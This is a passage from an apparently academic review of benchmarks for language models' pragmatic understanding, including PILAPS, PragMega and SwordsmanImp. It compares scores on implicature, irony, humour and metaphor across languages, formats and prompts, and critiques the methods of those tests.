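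The natural dialogues in ImplicatureX fit it less well. They also depend on context, yet unlimited thinking raised Qwen3-8B's recognition only from 36.0% to 38.7%. Either these implicatures are harder to work out from a transcript, or the true-or-false question discourages the model from accepting anything the speaker did not state. Kou and colleagues planned to put the same indirect replies to models in both wordings, which could have distinguished between the two explanations, but did not run that part of the study.

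## PILAPS: written scenarios and real dialogue in two languages

In ImplicatureX, models trailed people most on recorded telephone conversations, but that part of the test had only fifty items, all in English. *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, November 2026) compares written items with dialogue across more phenomena, in English and Mandarin Chinese. It has 1,886 multiple-choice items, 943 in each language.

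| Part | Items per language | Source | What it tests | Options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 165 | PragMega, a set of tests for people | Coherence, deceit, humour, indirect requests, irony, broken maxims, metaphor | 2 to 5 |
| Long dialogue | 60 | One television sitcom per language | Humour, irony, broken maxims | 4 or 5 |
| Short replies | 718 | The yes-or-no exchanges behind LUDWIG | Implicature | 2 |

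The short replies make up three quarters of the items but count as only one task out of eleven, because Cao and colleagues average over tasks instead of items. The sitcom dialogue is scripted, so it is "real" only in the sense that its writers wrote it for an audience and not for a test.

### PragMega and the 2022 results

Psychologists built PragMega to study people. According to MIT News' *When it comes to language, context matters*, Olessia Jouravlev collected or wrote 20 tasks on skills such as understanding jokes, sarcasm and changes of intonation. The 776 participants in *Three distinct components of pragmatic language use* each spent about eight hours on them. The researchers looked at which tasks the same people tended to do well on, and found three groups. One depends on social conventions and another on knowledge of how the world works. The third depends on intonation, so a text-only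 test cannot measure it. Pragmatic ability in people therefore seems to be several skills, and an average over many phenomena can hide a weakness in one of them.

Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022) gave seven of the tasks to language models in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*. Most items tell a short story that ends with a remark, then ask what the speaker meant. Each wrong option represents a particular mistake. In one story, Leslie asks Jane about the man she was with last night, and Jane replies, "The latte is unbelievable here."

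| Option | Type |
|---|---|
| Jane does not want to talk about it. | Correct |
| Jane thinks the café has the best latte in town. | Literal reading |
| Jane means that a coffee break is a bad time to discuss men. | Wrong inference |
| The man makes unbelievable lattes. | Association with words in the story |

Some items also have an irrelevant option. In one, a father whose children are fighting in the car says, "Oh, it is so pleasant here," and one of the options is that he has remembered his wife's birthday.

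The models of 2022 have since been superseded, but the pattern of their results shaped PILAPS. The smallest scored near chance, while the largest, including OpenAI's text-davinci-002, beat chance on nearly every task and came close to the 374 human participants on some. They did worst on humour, irony and broken conversational maxims, and text-davinci-002 chose the right punchline only 55% of the time. When the better models were wrong, they mostly chose the literal reading, as people occasionally did too.

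Hu and colleagues then removed the stories, leaving only the remark and the question. Accuracy fell most on irony, followed by deceit and broken maxims, for the three best models and for 30 people. It fell much less on metaphor and indirect requests. "I am getting cold" hints at a request in almost any setting, so a high score on indirect requests is weak evidence that a model uses the context.

They also shuffled the words of each story, including the speaker's remark. The models still did reasonably well on most tasks except metaphor, which suggests that certain words were enough to indicate the answer. The researchers did not test people on this version, so there is no human result for comparison.

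### From English into Mandarin

Direct translation can ruin an item of this kind, because if an idiom or pun is lost, the item tests whether the reader can make sense of an odd sentence. Cao and colleagues therefore adapted the scenarios and short replies to Chinese usage. In one exchange, someone asks, "Are you a morning person?" and hears, "I'm more of a night owl." The Mandarin version uses *yèmāozi*, literally "night cat", the usual Chinese expression for a person who stays up late.

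For each scenario, the procedure had three steps.

1. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a Mandarin version. Their instructions were to replace personal names and adapt cultural references. For metaphors, they also had to keep the underlying comparison.
2. Annotators rated the three versions from 1 to 5 on how natural they sounded, how well they kept the meaning, and whether the answer options still worked as intended.
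3. Annotators revised the best version and checked it against the English.

GPT-4o alone adapted the short replies, which annotators then checked. Cao and colleagues dropped five jokes whose puns had no Chinese equivalent. They did not test any of the three models that helped with the adaptation.

As evidence that the ratings were reliable, the PILAPS paper reports that two annotators scored items within one point of each other 97.4% of the time. That is a loose standard on a five-point scale, since two annotators who gave only fours and fives would always meet it. No native speakers took the adapted items as a test, so a flawed adaptation could still lower a model's Mandarin score.

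### How the sitcom items were chosen

Cao and colleagues took the long dialogues, without adapting them, from *The Big Bang Theory* for English and *My Own Swordsman*, a comedy set in an inn in Ming-dynasty China, for Mandarin. They chose 20 items each for humour, irony and broken maxims because Hu and colleagues had found the largest gaps between models and people in these three categories.

In one English item, Alex asks Ben whether he has considered a massage for his stiff neck. Ben says that he relishes the thought of a stranger covering him with oil. The model must work out that Ben finds the idea very unappealing.

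The researchers cut each scene's background to a short introduction and replaced the characters' names so that a model would be less likely to recognise the episode. But they kept the characters' lines almost unchanged, and transcripts of *The Big Bang Theory* are available online. A model that had seen those transcripts in training might remember what came next, which would help most on the humour items, where the right answer is the original punchline.

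### Scores on the written scenarios

The eight models range from Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, with 3 billion parameters, to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion, though the size of Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash is undisclosed. None comes from OpenAI or Anthropic. Cao and colleagues switched off or minimised reasoning in the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini models to keep it from interfering with their comparison of prompts. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what these models can do in thinking mode.

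The table gives accuracy on the scenarios when the prompt asks for the answer directly. Each figure averages three wordings of the prompt.

| Phenomenon | Chance | Eight models, English | Eight models, Mandarin | Gemini-3.5-Flash, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect requests | 25% | 86.7% | 80.8% | 96.7% |
| Deceit | 25% | 83.3% | 74.2% | 100% |
| Metaphor | 20% | 75.6% | 75.0% | 98.3% |
| Coherence | 50% | 74.3% | 72.7% | 91.7% |
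| Broken maxims | 25% | 68.3% | 58.3% | 98.3% |
| Irony | 25% | 65.7% | 65.7% | 97.3% |
| Humour | 20% | 61.3% | 58.5% | 100% |

In the deceit items, a character misleads someone and the model must say why. For example, a boy whose mother is about to serve boiled sprouts tells her that he has a terrible stomach ache. In the coherence items, the model only has to judge whether two sentences make a sensible story, so a score of 74.3% is less impressive there than on a task with four or five options.

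The eight-model averages hide large differences between models. On English humour, Llama-3.2-3B scored 23.3%, hardly better than guessing, while Gemini got every item right. Most phenomena have only 20 scenarios in each language, so a single item changes the score by five percentage points. Gemini averaged 97.5% on the English scenarios, which leaves almost no room for a stronger model to score higher.

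### The drop from scenarios to dialogue

Gemini averaged 86.4% on the English dialogue tasks, about eleven points below its average on the scenarios. The two averages cover different phenomena, since the dialogue tasks include the short replies and the scenarios include easy tasks such as indirect requests. Humour, irony and broken maxims appear in both the scenarios and the long dialogues, so they allow a closer comparison. Ten native speakers of each language, all from the University of Cambridge, also answered the long dialogue items.

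| | Eight models, scenarios | Eight models, long dialogue | Gemini, long dialogue | People, long dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English humour | 61.3% | 41.7% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| English irony | 65.7% | 54.4% | 95.0% | 85.0% |
| English maxims | 68.3% | 52.7% | 86.7% | 79.0% |
| Mandarin humour | 58.5% | 42.3% | 85.0% | 66.5% |
| Mandarin irony | 65.7% | 52.3% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| Mandarin maxims | 58.3% | 49.0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |

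Averaged over the three phenomena, every model did worse on the sitcom items than on the scenarios in both languages. In a regression by Cao and colleagues that controlled for model size, model origin and prompt wording, the odds of a right answer on long dialogue were about half those on a scenario.

They suggest that long dialogue is harder because a model has to combine information from several turns and pick up unstated social cues. That is plausible for the weaker models, most of which scored well below people. But on the same three phenomena in English, Gemini scored about 12 points lower on dialogue than on the scenarios and still beat people by 10, so part of the drop probably comes from the items. People did not take the scenarios in this study, so it is unknown how far their scores would have fallen.

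The problem is clearest in the humour items. In one, Jake has just broken up with his girlfriend, and when Daniel tells him to look on the bright side, Jake asks what that is. The right answer is the scriptwriters' line, "Only nine more months to Comic-Con." In one of the wrong answers, Daniel recalls spilling a drink all over a date, which some readers might find just as funny. People chose the original punchline only about two thirds of the time, so a model that scores higher may know the show, or how sitcoms usually work, as much as it has a better sense of humour.

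Scores on the short replies also depend heavily on the format. With its reasoning off, Qwen3-8B scored 67.0% on the English replies, about 13 points lower than Kou and colleagues found on LUDWIG. PILAPS includes some exchanges that LUDWIG doesn't, and it asks the model to answer with the number of the right option. In earlier tests on LUDWIG, lettered options had lowered one model's score.

### Four kinds of wrong answer

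The wrong options are labelled, so errors can be sorted into the four types from the latte and car examples: literal reading, wrong inference, association and irrelevance. Cao and colleagues left out coherence and short replies because these have only two options and no labels.

Literal readings made up 78.9% of the models' errors on the English scenarios and 66.0% on the Mandarin ones. If the published examples are typical, a model choosing randomly among the wrong options would pick a literal one about a third of the time, so the preference is strong. Cao and colleagues suggest that models choose the literal option because it shares the most wording with the speaker's remark. On long dialogue, the literal share fell to 52.4% in English and 47.0% in Mandarin, and models chose associations more often.

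Literal errors made up a smaller share of people's mistakes than of the models' on all three phenomena in both languages. The difference was largest on Mandarin irony, where 75.6% of the models' errors were literal, compared with 15.0% of people's. The human figure comes from only 20 errors, three of them literal. Pooling the models' errors also gives weaker models more influence, because they make most of the mistakes. Gemini made only six errors on the English scenarios with labelled options, all of them literal.

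### What reasoning prompts change

Cao and colleagues compared the direct prompt with a chain-of-thought prompt, which asks the model to think step by step, and a theory-of-mind prompt, which asks about the speaker's thoughts, feelings and intentions (*theory of mind* is the ability to reason about what others believe and want). With either of these two prompts, the model first writes its reasoning, then sees the item again with that reasoning and picks an option.

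| | Accuracy: direct | Accuracy: chain of thought | Accuracy: theory of mind | Literal errors: direct | Literal errors: chain of thought | Literal errors: theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English scenarios | 73.5% | 74.6% | 76.2% | 78.9% | 80.4% | 73.1% |
| Mandarin scenarios | 68.8% | 68.4% | 70.7% | 66.0% | 67.0% | 60.4% |
| English long dialogue | 49.6% | 48.3% | 52.9% | 52.4% | 54.7% | 50.7% |
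| Mandarin long dialogue | 47.9% | 49.4% | 53.8% | 47.0% | 50.9% | 46.2% |

The last three columns give the share of errors that are literal, which can rise even when the number of literal errors does not. On the English scenarios, chain of thought raised this share slightly because other errors became rarer, while literal errors stayed at roughly 20% of all answers. The theory-of-mind prompt had a clearer effect, cutting literal errors on these scenarios from about 21% of all answers to about 17%, while other errors rose by less than one point.

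Chain of thought helped most on the short replies, adding 4.5 points on average. The theory-of-mind prompt added 4.6 points on long dialogue, although in the regression this gain was not reliably larger than the prompt's effect on the other parts. The effects also varied by model. Theory-of-mind prompting raised Llama-3-8B's average by 4.3 points in English and 7.0 in Mandarin, but lowered Gemini's by more than a point in both languages.

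In the best of the three theory-of-mind wordings, the question is what the speaker thinks or wants "beyond the literal meaning". The literal reading is always wrong in the items with labelled options, so this wording gives away part of the answer. Testing whether the prompt improves understanding would also require items in which speakers mean exactly what they say, because a model that had only learned to avoid the literal option would fail those.

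An earlier experiment on PragMega raises the same doubt. Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, gave GPT-4o a summary of Grice's theory before each question. Its accuracy rose from 84.2% to 94.0%, above the human baseline, and its score on irony rose from 69% to 92%. When the prompt only named Grice's theory, GPT-4o scored 90.2%. When the prompt named an invented theory, in which meaning depends on the physical distance between speaker and listener, GPT-4o scored 90.0%. It scored 84.0% when the prompt named graph theory, which has nothing to do with conversation.

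Much of the gain therefore seems to come from any hint that the question is about interpreting a speaker. The full summary of Grice's theory added about four more points. The 520 questions appear to be 104 different items, each repeated with its options in five different orders, so four points amount to about four items.

### Where the models come from

Averaged over all tasks and models, accuracy was 66.8% in English and 63.5% in Mandarin. The differences between models were larger than this difference between languages. Random guessing would average about 28%.

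| Model | Developed in | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | US | 93.5% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | China | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | China | 71.2% | 75.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | US | 66.8% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | China | 59.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | China | 58.4% | 59.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | US | 53.0% | 41.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | US | 51.1% | 36.3% |

The Chinese models averaged 67.4% in English and 70.7% in Mandarin, while the American models averaged 66.1% and 56.3%. The difference also appears in the adapted scenarios, so it is not an effect of the Mandarin sitcom.

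Cao and colleagues found that the pattern remained when they left out any one model. The simplest explanation is still possible, though: the pattern may come mostly from the three Llama models. Each of them lost 11 to 15 points in Mandarin, while Gemini lost less than one. Meta says only about 8% of the Llama 3 training mixture was multilingual, whereas DeepSeek's training data contained a lot of Chinese. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate a model's origin from its family, and treat the result as a description of these eight models.

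### A Chinese sitcom test from 2024

An earlier test, SwordsmanImp, also uses dialogue from *My Own Swordsman*. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Conversational Implicature*, Yue, Song and colleagues (2024) searched the show's scripts for lines that deliberately break one of Grice's maxims. They kept a line only if the speaker could cancel what it implied, which excludes entailments such as those in GRICE. The test has 200 dialogues, which average nearly seven turns and come with four interpretations each.

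In one of them, a young woman named Wei lets slip that she sneaked out of her home in the capital. When her companion reacts, she claims she meant that she skated out, because the streets are icy. Her excuse depends on a Chinese character that can mean either "sneak" or "skate". The right answer is that she is covering up her mistake.

In November 2023, GPT-4 chose the right interpretation for 94.0% of the dialogues. Ten native speakers averaged 93.1% on a sample of 32. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 24.0%, no better than guessing, although it had exceeded 60% on PragMega. Yue and colleagues attribute the difference to the longer dialogues, but the test was also in Chinese instead of English, and their data cannot separate the two effects.

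They also asked five models to explain 32 of the lines in their own words, and had 15 linguistics students rate the explanations. CausalLM, an open model with 14 billion parameters, had scored 78.5% on the multiple-choice questions, against 55.0% for GPT-3.5-turbo, but its explanations were rated less reasonable, at 2.33 against 3.17. GPT-4's averaged 4.24. PILAPS uses only multiple choice, so it may similarly overrate models that can recognise a good interpretation but not produce one.

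### Two tests in Slovene

*From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (Brglez and Vintar, 2025) introduces two Slovene tests adapted from existing ones. SloPragMega has 105 of PragMega's irony, metaphor and humour items. Students and professional translators adapted them by hand, and often had to write something new. In one English joke, a famous French mime has died and the doctor says, "He went quietly." Slovene has no single word for both "silently" and "peacefully", so in the Slovene version a circus dismisses two clowns, who leave *brez cirkusa*, which means both "without a circus" and "without a fuss".

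The other test, SloPragEval, has 300 items from MultiPragEval, which was written in Korean and then translated into English, German and Chinese. The remark in each item either breaks one of Grice's maxims or is meant literally. The table shows accuracy on the 240 test items, with the question in Slovene.

| Remark | People | GPT-5 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 95% | 97% | 98% |
| Breaks Quality | 92% | 92% | 81% |
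| Breaks Relation | 89% | 85% | 82% |
| Breaks Quantity | 81% | 66% | 64% |
| Breaks Manner | 67% | 67% | 62% |
| Average | 85% | 81% | 77% |

The literal items, which PILAPS lacks, show that GPT-5 did not achieve its scores by looking for a hidden meaning in every remark. Its clearest weakness was in remarks that say too little or too much. People also found the Manner items hard, which suggests that some of those items are unclear.

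On SloPragMega, by contrast, GPT-5 averaged 99% and got every joke right. Brglez and Vintar warn that its training data may have included the English originals, and that even the adapted items are close enough to them that a model could work through English. Translation can also distort comparisons between languages. With MultiPragEval, they often had to consult the versions in other languages to find out what an English item meant. GPT-4 scored 81% on that test in Korean but 75% in English, and the flawed English wording may explain part of the gap.

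## Why scores differ between phenomena

The eight models in PILAPS averaged 86.7% on English indirect requests and 61.3% on humour, and every other test set with several phenomena shows similar gaps. Some inferences may be harder for models than others, but the gaps could also arise because people disagree about the right answer, because of the answer format, because a model can judge a reply without being able to produce one, or because training and prompts prepared it better for some phenomena than for others.

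### How often "some" means "not all"

Linguists usually treat the inference from "some" to "not all" as the standard example of a generalised implicature, which arises unless the context blocks it. Degen (2015), in *Investigating the distribution of some (but not all) implicatures*, tested this on 1,363 utterances containing "some" from recorded telephone calls, excluding cases such as "some list", where "not all" makes no sense.

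The 243 participants read utterances along with up to ten preceding lines. Under each utterance they saw a copy with "but not all" inserted after "some", and rated from 1 to 7 how similar the two were in meaning. If the speaker already meant "not all", the extra words should change little and the rating should be high. Most utterances received ten ratings.

| Utterance | Average rating |
|---|---|
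| That would take some planning. | 1.4 |
| You sound like you've got some small ones in the background. | 1.5 |
| I'd love to have, have some animals. | 4.0 |
| I sold some of them. | 6.8 |
| I like some country music. | 6.9 |

Only 44.7% of ratings were above the midpoint, and 46.6% were below it. Ratings varied with wording and context. For example, "some of the cashews" suggests "not all" more strongly than "some cashews", because "of the" points to a particular group that the speaker could have described with "all".

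Participants might have spread their answers over the scale just to use all of it. Degen replies that random ratings would give nearly every utterance an average close to 4, but many averages were very low or very high. A stronger objection is that "some, but not all, planning" is barely English, so some low ratings may reflect the odd wording of the comparison sentence. The 44.7% is therefore not the rate at which listeners draw the implicature, though Breheny, Sun and Tian, in *Rates of scalar inferences beyond 'some'*, summarise the result as showing that "not all" is unavailable about half the time.

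IMPPRES gives every "some" sentence the same pragmatic label. Its example "Some skateboards tipped over" uses "some" without "of the", and the skateboards haven't been mentioned before. Degen linked both features to weaker implicatures, so a model that reads the sentence literally may agree with many human readers.

### From "some" to "warm"

Van Tiel and colleagues found in 2016 that people draw scalar inferences much more readily for some word pairs than for others, which linguists call *scalar diversity*. As *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) summarises their results, "some" strongly suggests "not all", but "warm" rarely suggests "not hot".

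A single answer key hides this variation. The invented figures below show how an average reader would score if the key always gave the pragmatic answer, and if it gave the answer most people chose.

| Inference | People who draw it | Score, pragmatic key | Score, majority key |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Some", so not all | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| "Good", so not excellent | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| "Warm", so not hot | 20% | 20% | 80% |
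| Average | | 57% | 77% |

The same people would score 57% or 77% depending on the answer key. So would a model that matched the human proportions exactly, while one that always gave the majority answer would score 100% on the majority key.

*Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics and Scalar Diversity* (2024) used 152 items from earlier experiments in which about 40 people answered questions such as whether Mary, who says a problem is hard, thinks it is not unsolvable. The researchers reduced the answers to one "yes" or "no" per item, so an item that split people 21 to 19 could get the same label as one on which all 40 agreed.

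Gaps in a model's knowledge of word meanings, as well as variation among readers, can make scores differ between scales. BERT failed on "good" and "excellent" in IMPPRES because it treated them as synonyms.

### The same items in different formats

Answer format can raise or lower scores on every phenomenon, and it can also change which phenomena look hard. Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put the same 60 word pairs, each in 100 sentences, to six small models in three formats. For the sentence "The movie is good", these were:

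- **Probability:** compare the probabilities the model gives to "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent" as the next sentence.
- **Yes or no:** ask separately whether each of the two follows, and compare the probabilities of "Yes".
- **Two options:** show both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, and ask which one follows.

The models chose the pragmatic reading least often in the probability format and most often with two options. Correlations between the probability scores and the scores from prompts were weak, mostly between 0.10 and 0.25 and sometimes negative, so the formats also differed in which items were easy.

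The design probably contributes to both extremes. The pragmatic sentence contains the extra word "not", which lowers its probability, and Cho's formula does not correct for length. In the two-option format, the pragmatic sentence was always option 1, so a model that answered "1" every time would score 100%.

Alibaba's three Qwen2 models behaved much as if they were doing this. Their accuracy was often close to 100% and, in eight of nine combinations of model and prompt, virtually identical for all 60 pairs. The same models did distinguish between the pairs when given yes-or-no questions, so the format with the highest scores had hidden the difference between strong and weak implicatures. The models are small and old, but a fixed option order would cause the same problem with a new one.

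Which maxim is harder for models can depend on whether they choose from options or answer in their own words. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 test in Korean that used both formats. When models chose from options, they did well on remarks that broke the maxim of Quality and poorly on those that broke Relation. The pattern reversed when they explained the remarks in their own words.

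### Judging a reply and producing one

Most pragmatics benchmarks test models as listeners. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) compares the listener and speaker roles on the same items. A model judges whether a reply or sentence is appropriate when it is the listener, and has to produce one when it is the speaker.

One task used German prompts that presuppose something false about politics. The speaker succeeded by rejecting the presupposition. The listener saw the prompt, the presupposition spelled out, and an answer, and had to say whether the answer accepted the presupposition, rejected it or left this unclear. Human annotators had already labelled the answers.

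The other pragmatic task concerned word choice. Someone who speaks of "a sun" instead of "the sun" suggests there are several. Linguists call this an *antipresupposition*, because using the weaker word suggests that the presupposition of the stronger one does not hold. The speaker chose between two words to complete a German story, and the listener judged a completed version.

| Task | Model | As listener | As speaker |
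|---|---|---|---|
| False presuppositions, scenarios | Mistral-7B | 33% | 2% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 16% |
| | GPT-4o | 78% | 84% |
| False presuppositions, claims | Mistral-7B | 38% | 10% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 43% | 21% |
| | GPT-4o | 63% | 38% |
| Word choice | Qwen3-14B | 98% | 42% |
| | GPT-4o | 92% | 67% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 99% | 97% |
| | GPT-5 | 86% | 100% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 100% |

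Sieker and Zarrieß conclude that many models are better at judging than at speaking, but the evidence from false presuppositions is weaker than it looks. Guessing among three labels would score about 33%, so Mistral's 33% and 38% show almost no ability to judge. Models also had an easier task as listeners, because they were told the presupposition, while as speakers they had to notice it, know that it was false and decide to object. GPT-4o's 25-point gap on the false claims is stronger evidence, but any of these extra steps could explain it.

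The word-choice task gives the speaker and the listener two options each, so their scores are easier to compare. The gap between them depended on the word. When the story called for "the", many models chose it no more often than chance, although they reliably rejected the wrong word in a finished sentence. When it called for "a", most chose correctly nearly every time. They seem to have preferred "a" by default, possibly because the story contained an indefinite article. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not have this difficulty and did better as speakers than as listeners.

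A third task, on logical deduction, provides little evidence about pragmatics, and some of its scores reflect answers in the wrong format. Qwen3-14B scored 0% as a speaker because none of its answers were in a readable format.

The study included no tasks on implicature or figurative language, so its results cannot explain why models do better on indirect requests than on humour. They do affect how much to trust free-answer scores, which a model often assigns. GPT-4o's labels for answers to the false claims matched the human labels only 63% of the time.

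### What further training improved

If training prepares models unevenly, extra training should help some phenomena more than others. Park and colleagues trained models on practice questions the models had written themselves, then tested them on LUDWIG and three other sets. On PragMega, their best 14-billion-parameter model scored 85.8%, compared with 86.4% for people.

The remaining set, ALTPRAG, comes from *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* and consists of remarks with two possible replies. In one item, a teacher tells Sam that he has too much on his plate. One reply thanks the teacher for the concern, and the other says that Sam likes it that way. The model explains in its own words what is meant, and GPT-4.1 scores the answer against a reference. The table shows how much each model improved with the training.

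| Model | PragMega | LUDWIG | MetoQA | ALTPRAG score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +4.1 points | +3.8 points | +8.5 points | 7.78 to 8.14 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +6.5 points | +1.7 points | +7.7 points | 7.39 to 7.72 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +9.5 points | +6.3 points | +4.4 points | 7.41 to 7.47 |

Metonymy gained most in two of the three models and PragMega in the third. Some of the gains are small in absolute terms. The PragMega percentages are consistent with a set of 169 items, on which Qwen3-14B's 4.1-point gain would be seven more correct answers.

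Park and colleagues attribute the gains to training on answers that compared a speaker's words with the alternatives. To check this, they trained a second version of Qwen3-14B on answers written with general advice about pragmatics but no instruction to compare alternatives.

| Qwen3-14B | PragMega | LUDWIG | MetoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 81.7% | 82.7% | 71.8% |
| Trained with general advice | 84.6% | 84.3% | 76.2% |
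| Trained to compare alternatives | 85.8% | 86.5% | 80.3% |

General advice produced much of the improvement. Comparing alternatives added four points on metonymy but only two items on PragMega. The gain on metonymy is odd because metonymy seems to depend more on knowledge than on comparing alternatives. In one MetoQA item, "blue jacket" means a sailor. The model wrote its own training questions, so it cannot have learned many new facts from them. It may have become better at using what it knew, or learned to avoid the literal option.

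GPT-4.1-mini sorted the wrong answers on PragMega into types, and agreed with human annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. Training cut literal readings from 30 to 15, missed intentions from 40 to 22, and misread jokes and figures of speech from 8 to 4. It did not reduce the cases where a model read too much into a remark or misjudged whether two events were connected, so the models got better at looking beyond the literal words but not at judging how much to infer.

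Generating alternatives may not be the hard part for a language model. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, built systems in which language models suggested other things a speaker could have said or meant and rated them. The suggestions were reliably usable, but the models were worse at judging the suggestions' technical properties than at giving intuitive judgements.

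The effects of earlier training stages also depended on both the test and the model. *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* compared 22 models after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. Both kinds of tuning improved scores on ALTPRAG, especially for what the paper calls cognitive-pragmatic scenarios. On LUDWIG, however, preference tuning lowered the scores of all three models that Kou and colleagues followed.

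### Theory in the prompt

Prompts can affect phenomena more selectively than training does. Sato and colleagues found that adding a summary of Grice's theory to the prompt raised GPT-4o's overall score on PragMega, and they broke the gain down by phenomenon.

| Phenomenon | Answer only | Step by step | With Grice's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceit | 97% | 93% | 97% |
| Indirect requests | 93% | 90% | 95% |
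| Metaphor | 88% | 90% | 96% |
| Broken maxims | 76% | 78% | 89% |
| Irony | 69% | 86% | 92% |

Irony scores rose most in GPT-4o and in four of the five other models. But 17 of GPT-4o's 23 points came from thinking step by step, without the theory. The theory seems to have mattered more for broken maxims, where step-by-step thinking added only two points and the summary of the theory added another 11. That summary lists the maxims, which is a direct hint for questions about why a character broke one. Each phenomenon has only about 20 to 25 different items, so 11 points is about two items.

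GPT-4o also had the most room to improve on irony. The theory removed about three quarters of its errors on irony, two thirds on metaphor and just over half on broken maxims. The three phenomena differ much less by this measure than by points gained.

Grice's theory lowered some scores in small models. Accuracy on deceit fell from 77% to 66% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 82% to 72% in Qwen2.5-7B, possibly because the theory assumes a cooperative speaker, while the characters in these items are trying to mislead someone. Sato and colleagues found no consistent effect on deceit across models.

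### Models trained on a child's share of text

Scores may also differ because some phenomena take more training text to learn than others. Askari and colleagues compared OLMo-1B, which was trained on 3 trillion tokens, with eight models from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on limited text. Four of the eight were trained on fewer than 10 million tokens and four on fewer than 100 million.

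The researchers adapted a test from a 1996 study in which children watched one puppet ask a question and two others answer, then picked the puppet whose answer was silly or funny because it broke a maxim. They used GPT-4 to help expand the original 25 exchanges to 2,250 and checked the results. A model passes an item if it gives the appropriate answer a higher probability than the bad one, after correction for length, so guessing scores 50%.

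| Rule | Example of a bad answer | Under 10M tokens | Under 100M | OLMo-1B | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say enough | How do you prefer your tea? In a cup. | 48% | 58% | 76% | 58% |
| Don't say too much | My best friend is Peter. He wears clothes. | 47% | 59% | 83% | 78% |
| Be truthful | I live on the moon. | 69% | 74% | 83% | 100% |
| Be relevant | What games do you know? I know your name. | 61% | 70% | 84% | 100% |
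| Be polite | Do you like my dress? I hate it. | 63% | 64% | 67% | 93% |

Scores on the two Quantity rules improved most with more training text, and scores on politeness improved least. A model can learn from little text that people rarely write sentences like "I live on the moon", and can reject them for that reason. The answer "In a cup" is true, grammatical and common, and is bad only because it doesn't give the information the question asked for.

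The politeness results may reflect the test method more than the models' grasp of politeness. The test measures likelihood, and "I hate it" is rude but not unlikely. OLMo-1B differs from the BabyLMs in architecture and in the content of its training data, so its lead cannot be attributed entirely to the amount of text.

The comparison with children is rough. The eight children, mostly aged six or seven, judged five exchanges for each rule, so their 58% rests on about 40 answers. They also had to point out the bad answer, while the models only had to assign it a lower probability. Neither the children nor the models had to say what the bad answer implied, so the test covers only the first step of Grice's argument, noticing that something is off.

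### Ranking the explanations

The evidence supports the explanations to different degrees.

1. **Disagreement about the right answer** has the best support. Degen measured it directly, and the people who took PUB matched its answer key closely on sarcasm but poorly on scalar implicature. It accounts for much of the trouble with scalar items and for less of the trouble with irony, on which people largely agree.
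2. **Answer format** also has strong support, because the same items produced different scores and even a different order of difficulty. The weakness is that the cleanest comparison used small models and fixed the order of the options.
3. **A real difficulty in going beyond the literal words** has moderate support. Training and prompts that reduced literal readings raised scores, often most on irony and metonymy. The gains are a handful of items in some cases, and part of them may come from learning to avoid the literal option.
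4. **The amount of training text** explains differences between the maxims in very small models, with little evidence about large ones.
5. **The gap between judging and producing** has the least support as an explanation for differences between phenomena. It exists in some models, but nobody has measured it for implicature, irony or humour.

Many published comparisons cannot decide between these explanations because more than the phenomenon changes.

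| Comparison | What else differs |
|---|---|
| Coherence and metaphor in PILAPS | Two options against five |
| Discourse and natural dialogue in ImplicatureX | Newspaper text against transcribed telephone calls |
| Sarcasm and idiom in FLUTE | Labels that follow the literal words against labels that follow the intended meaning |
| Scalar implicature and metonymy in PUB | A disputed pragmatic key against factual answers |

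A simple correction deals with the number of options. If a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the options, the share it knows is

(score − chance) / (100% − chance)

In the English PILAPS scenarios, the eight models scored 74.3% on coherence, the fourth highest of the seven phenomena, and 61.3% on humour, the lowest. After correction for chance, humour falls to 52% and coherence to 49%, which makes coherence the lowest.

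There is no such formula for differences in source and label rule, but comparing models with people on the same items helps. On the English sitcom dialogues in PILAPS, the eight models and the human participants all did worst on humour. Relative to people, though, the models were weakest on irony, where they trailed by 31 points, compared with 26 on broken maxims and 24 on humour.
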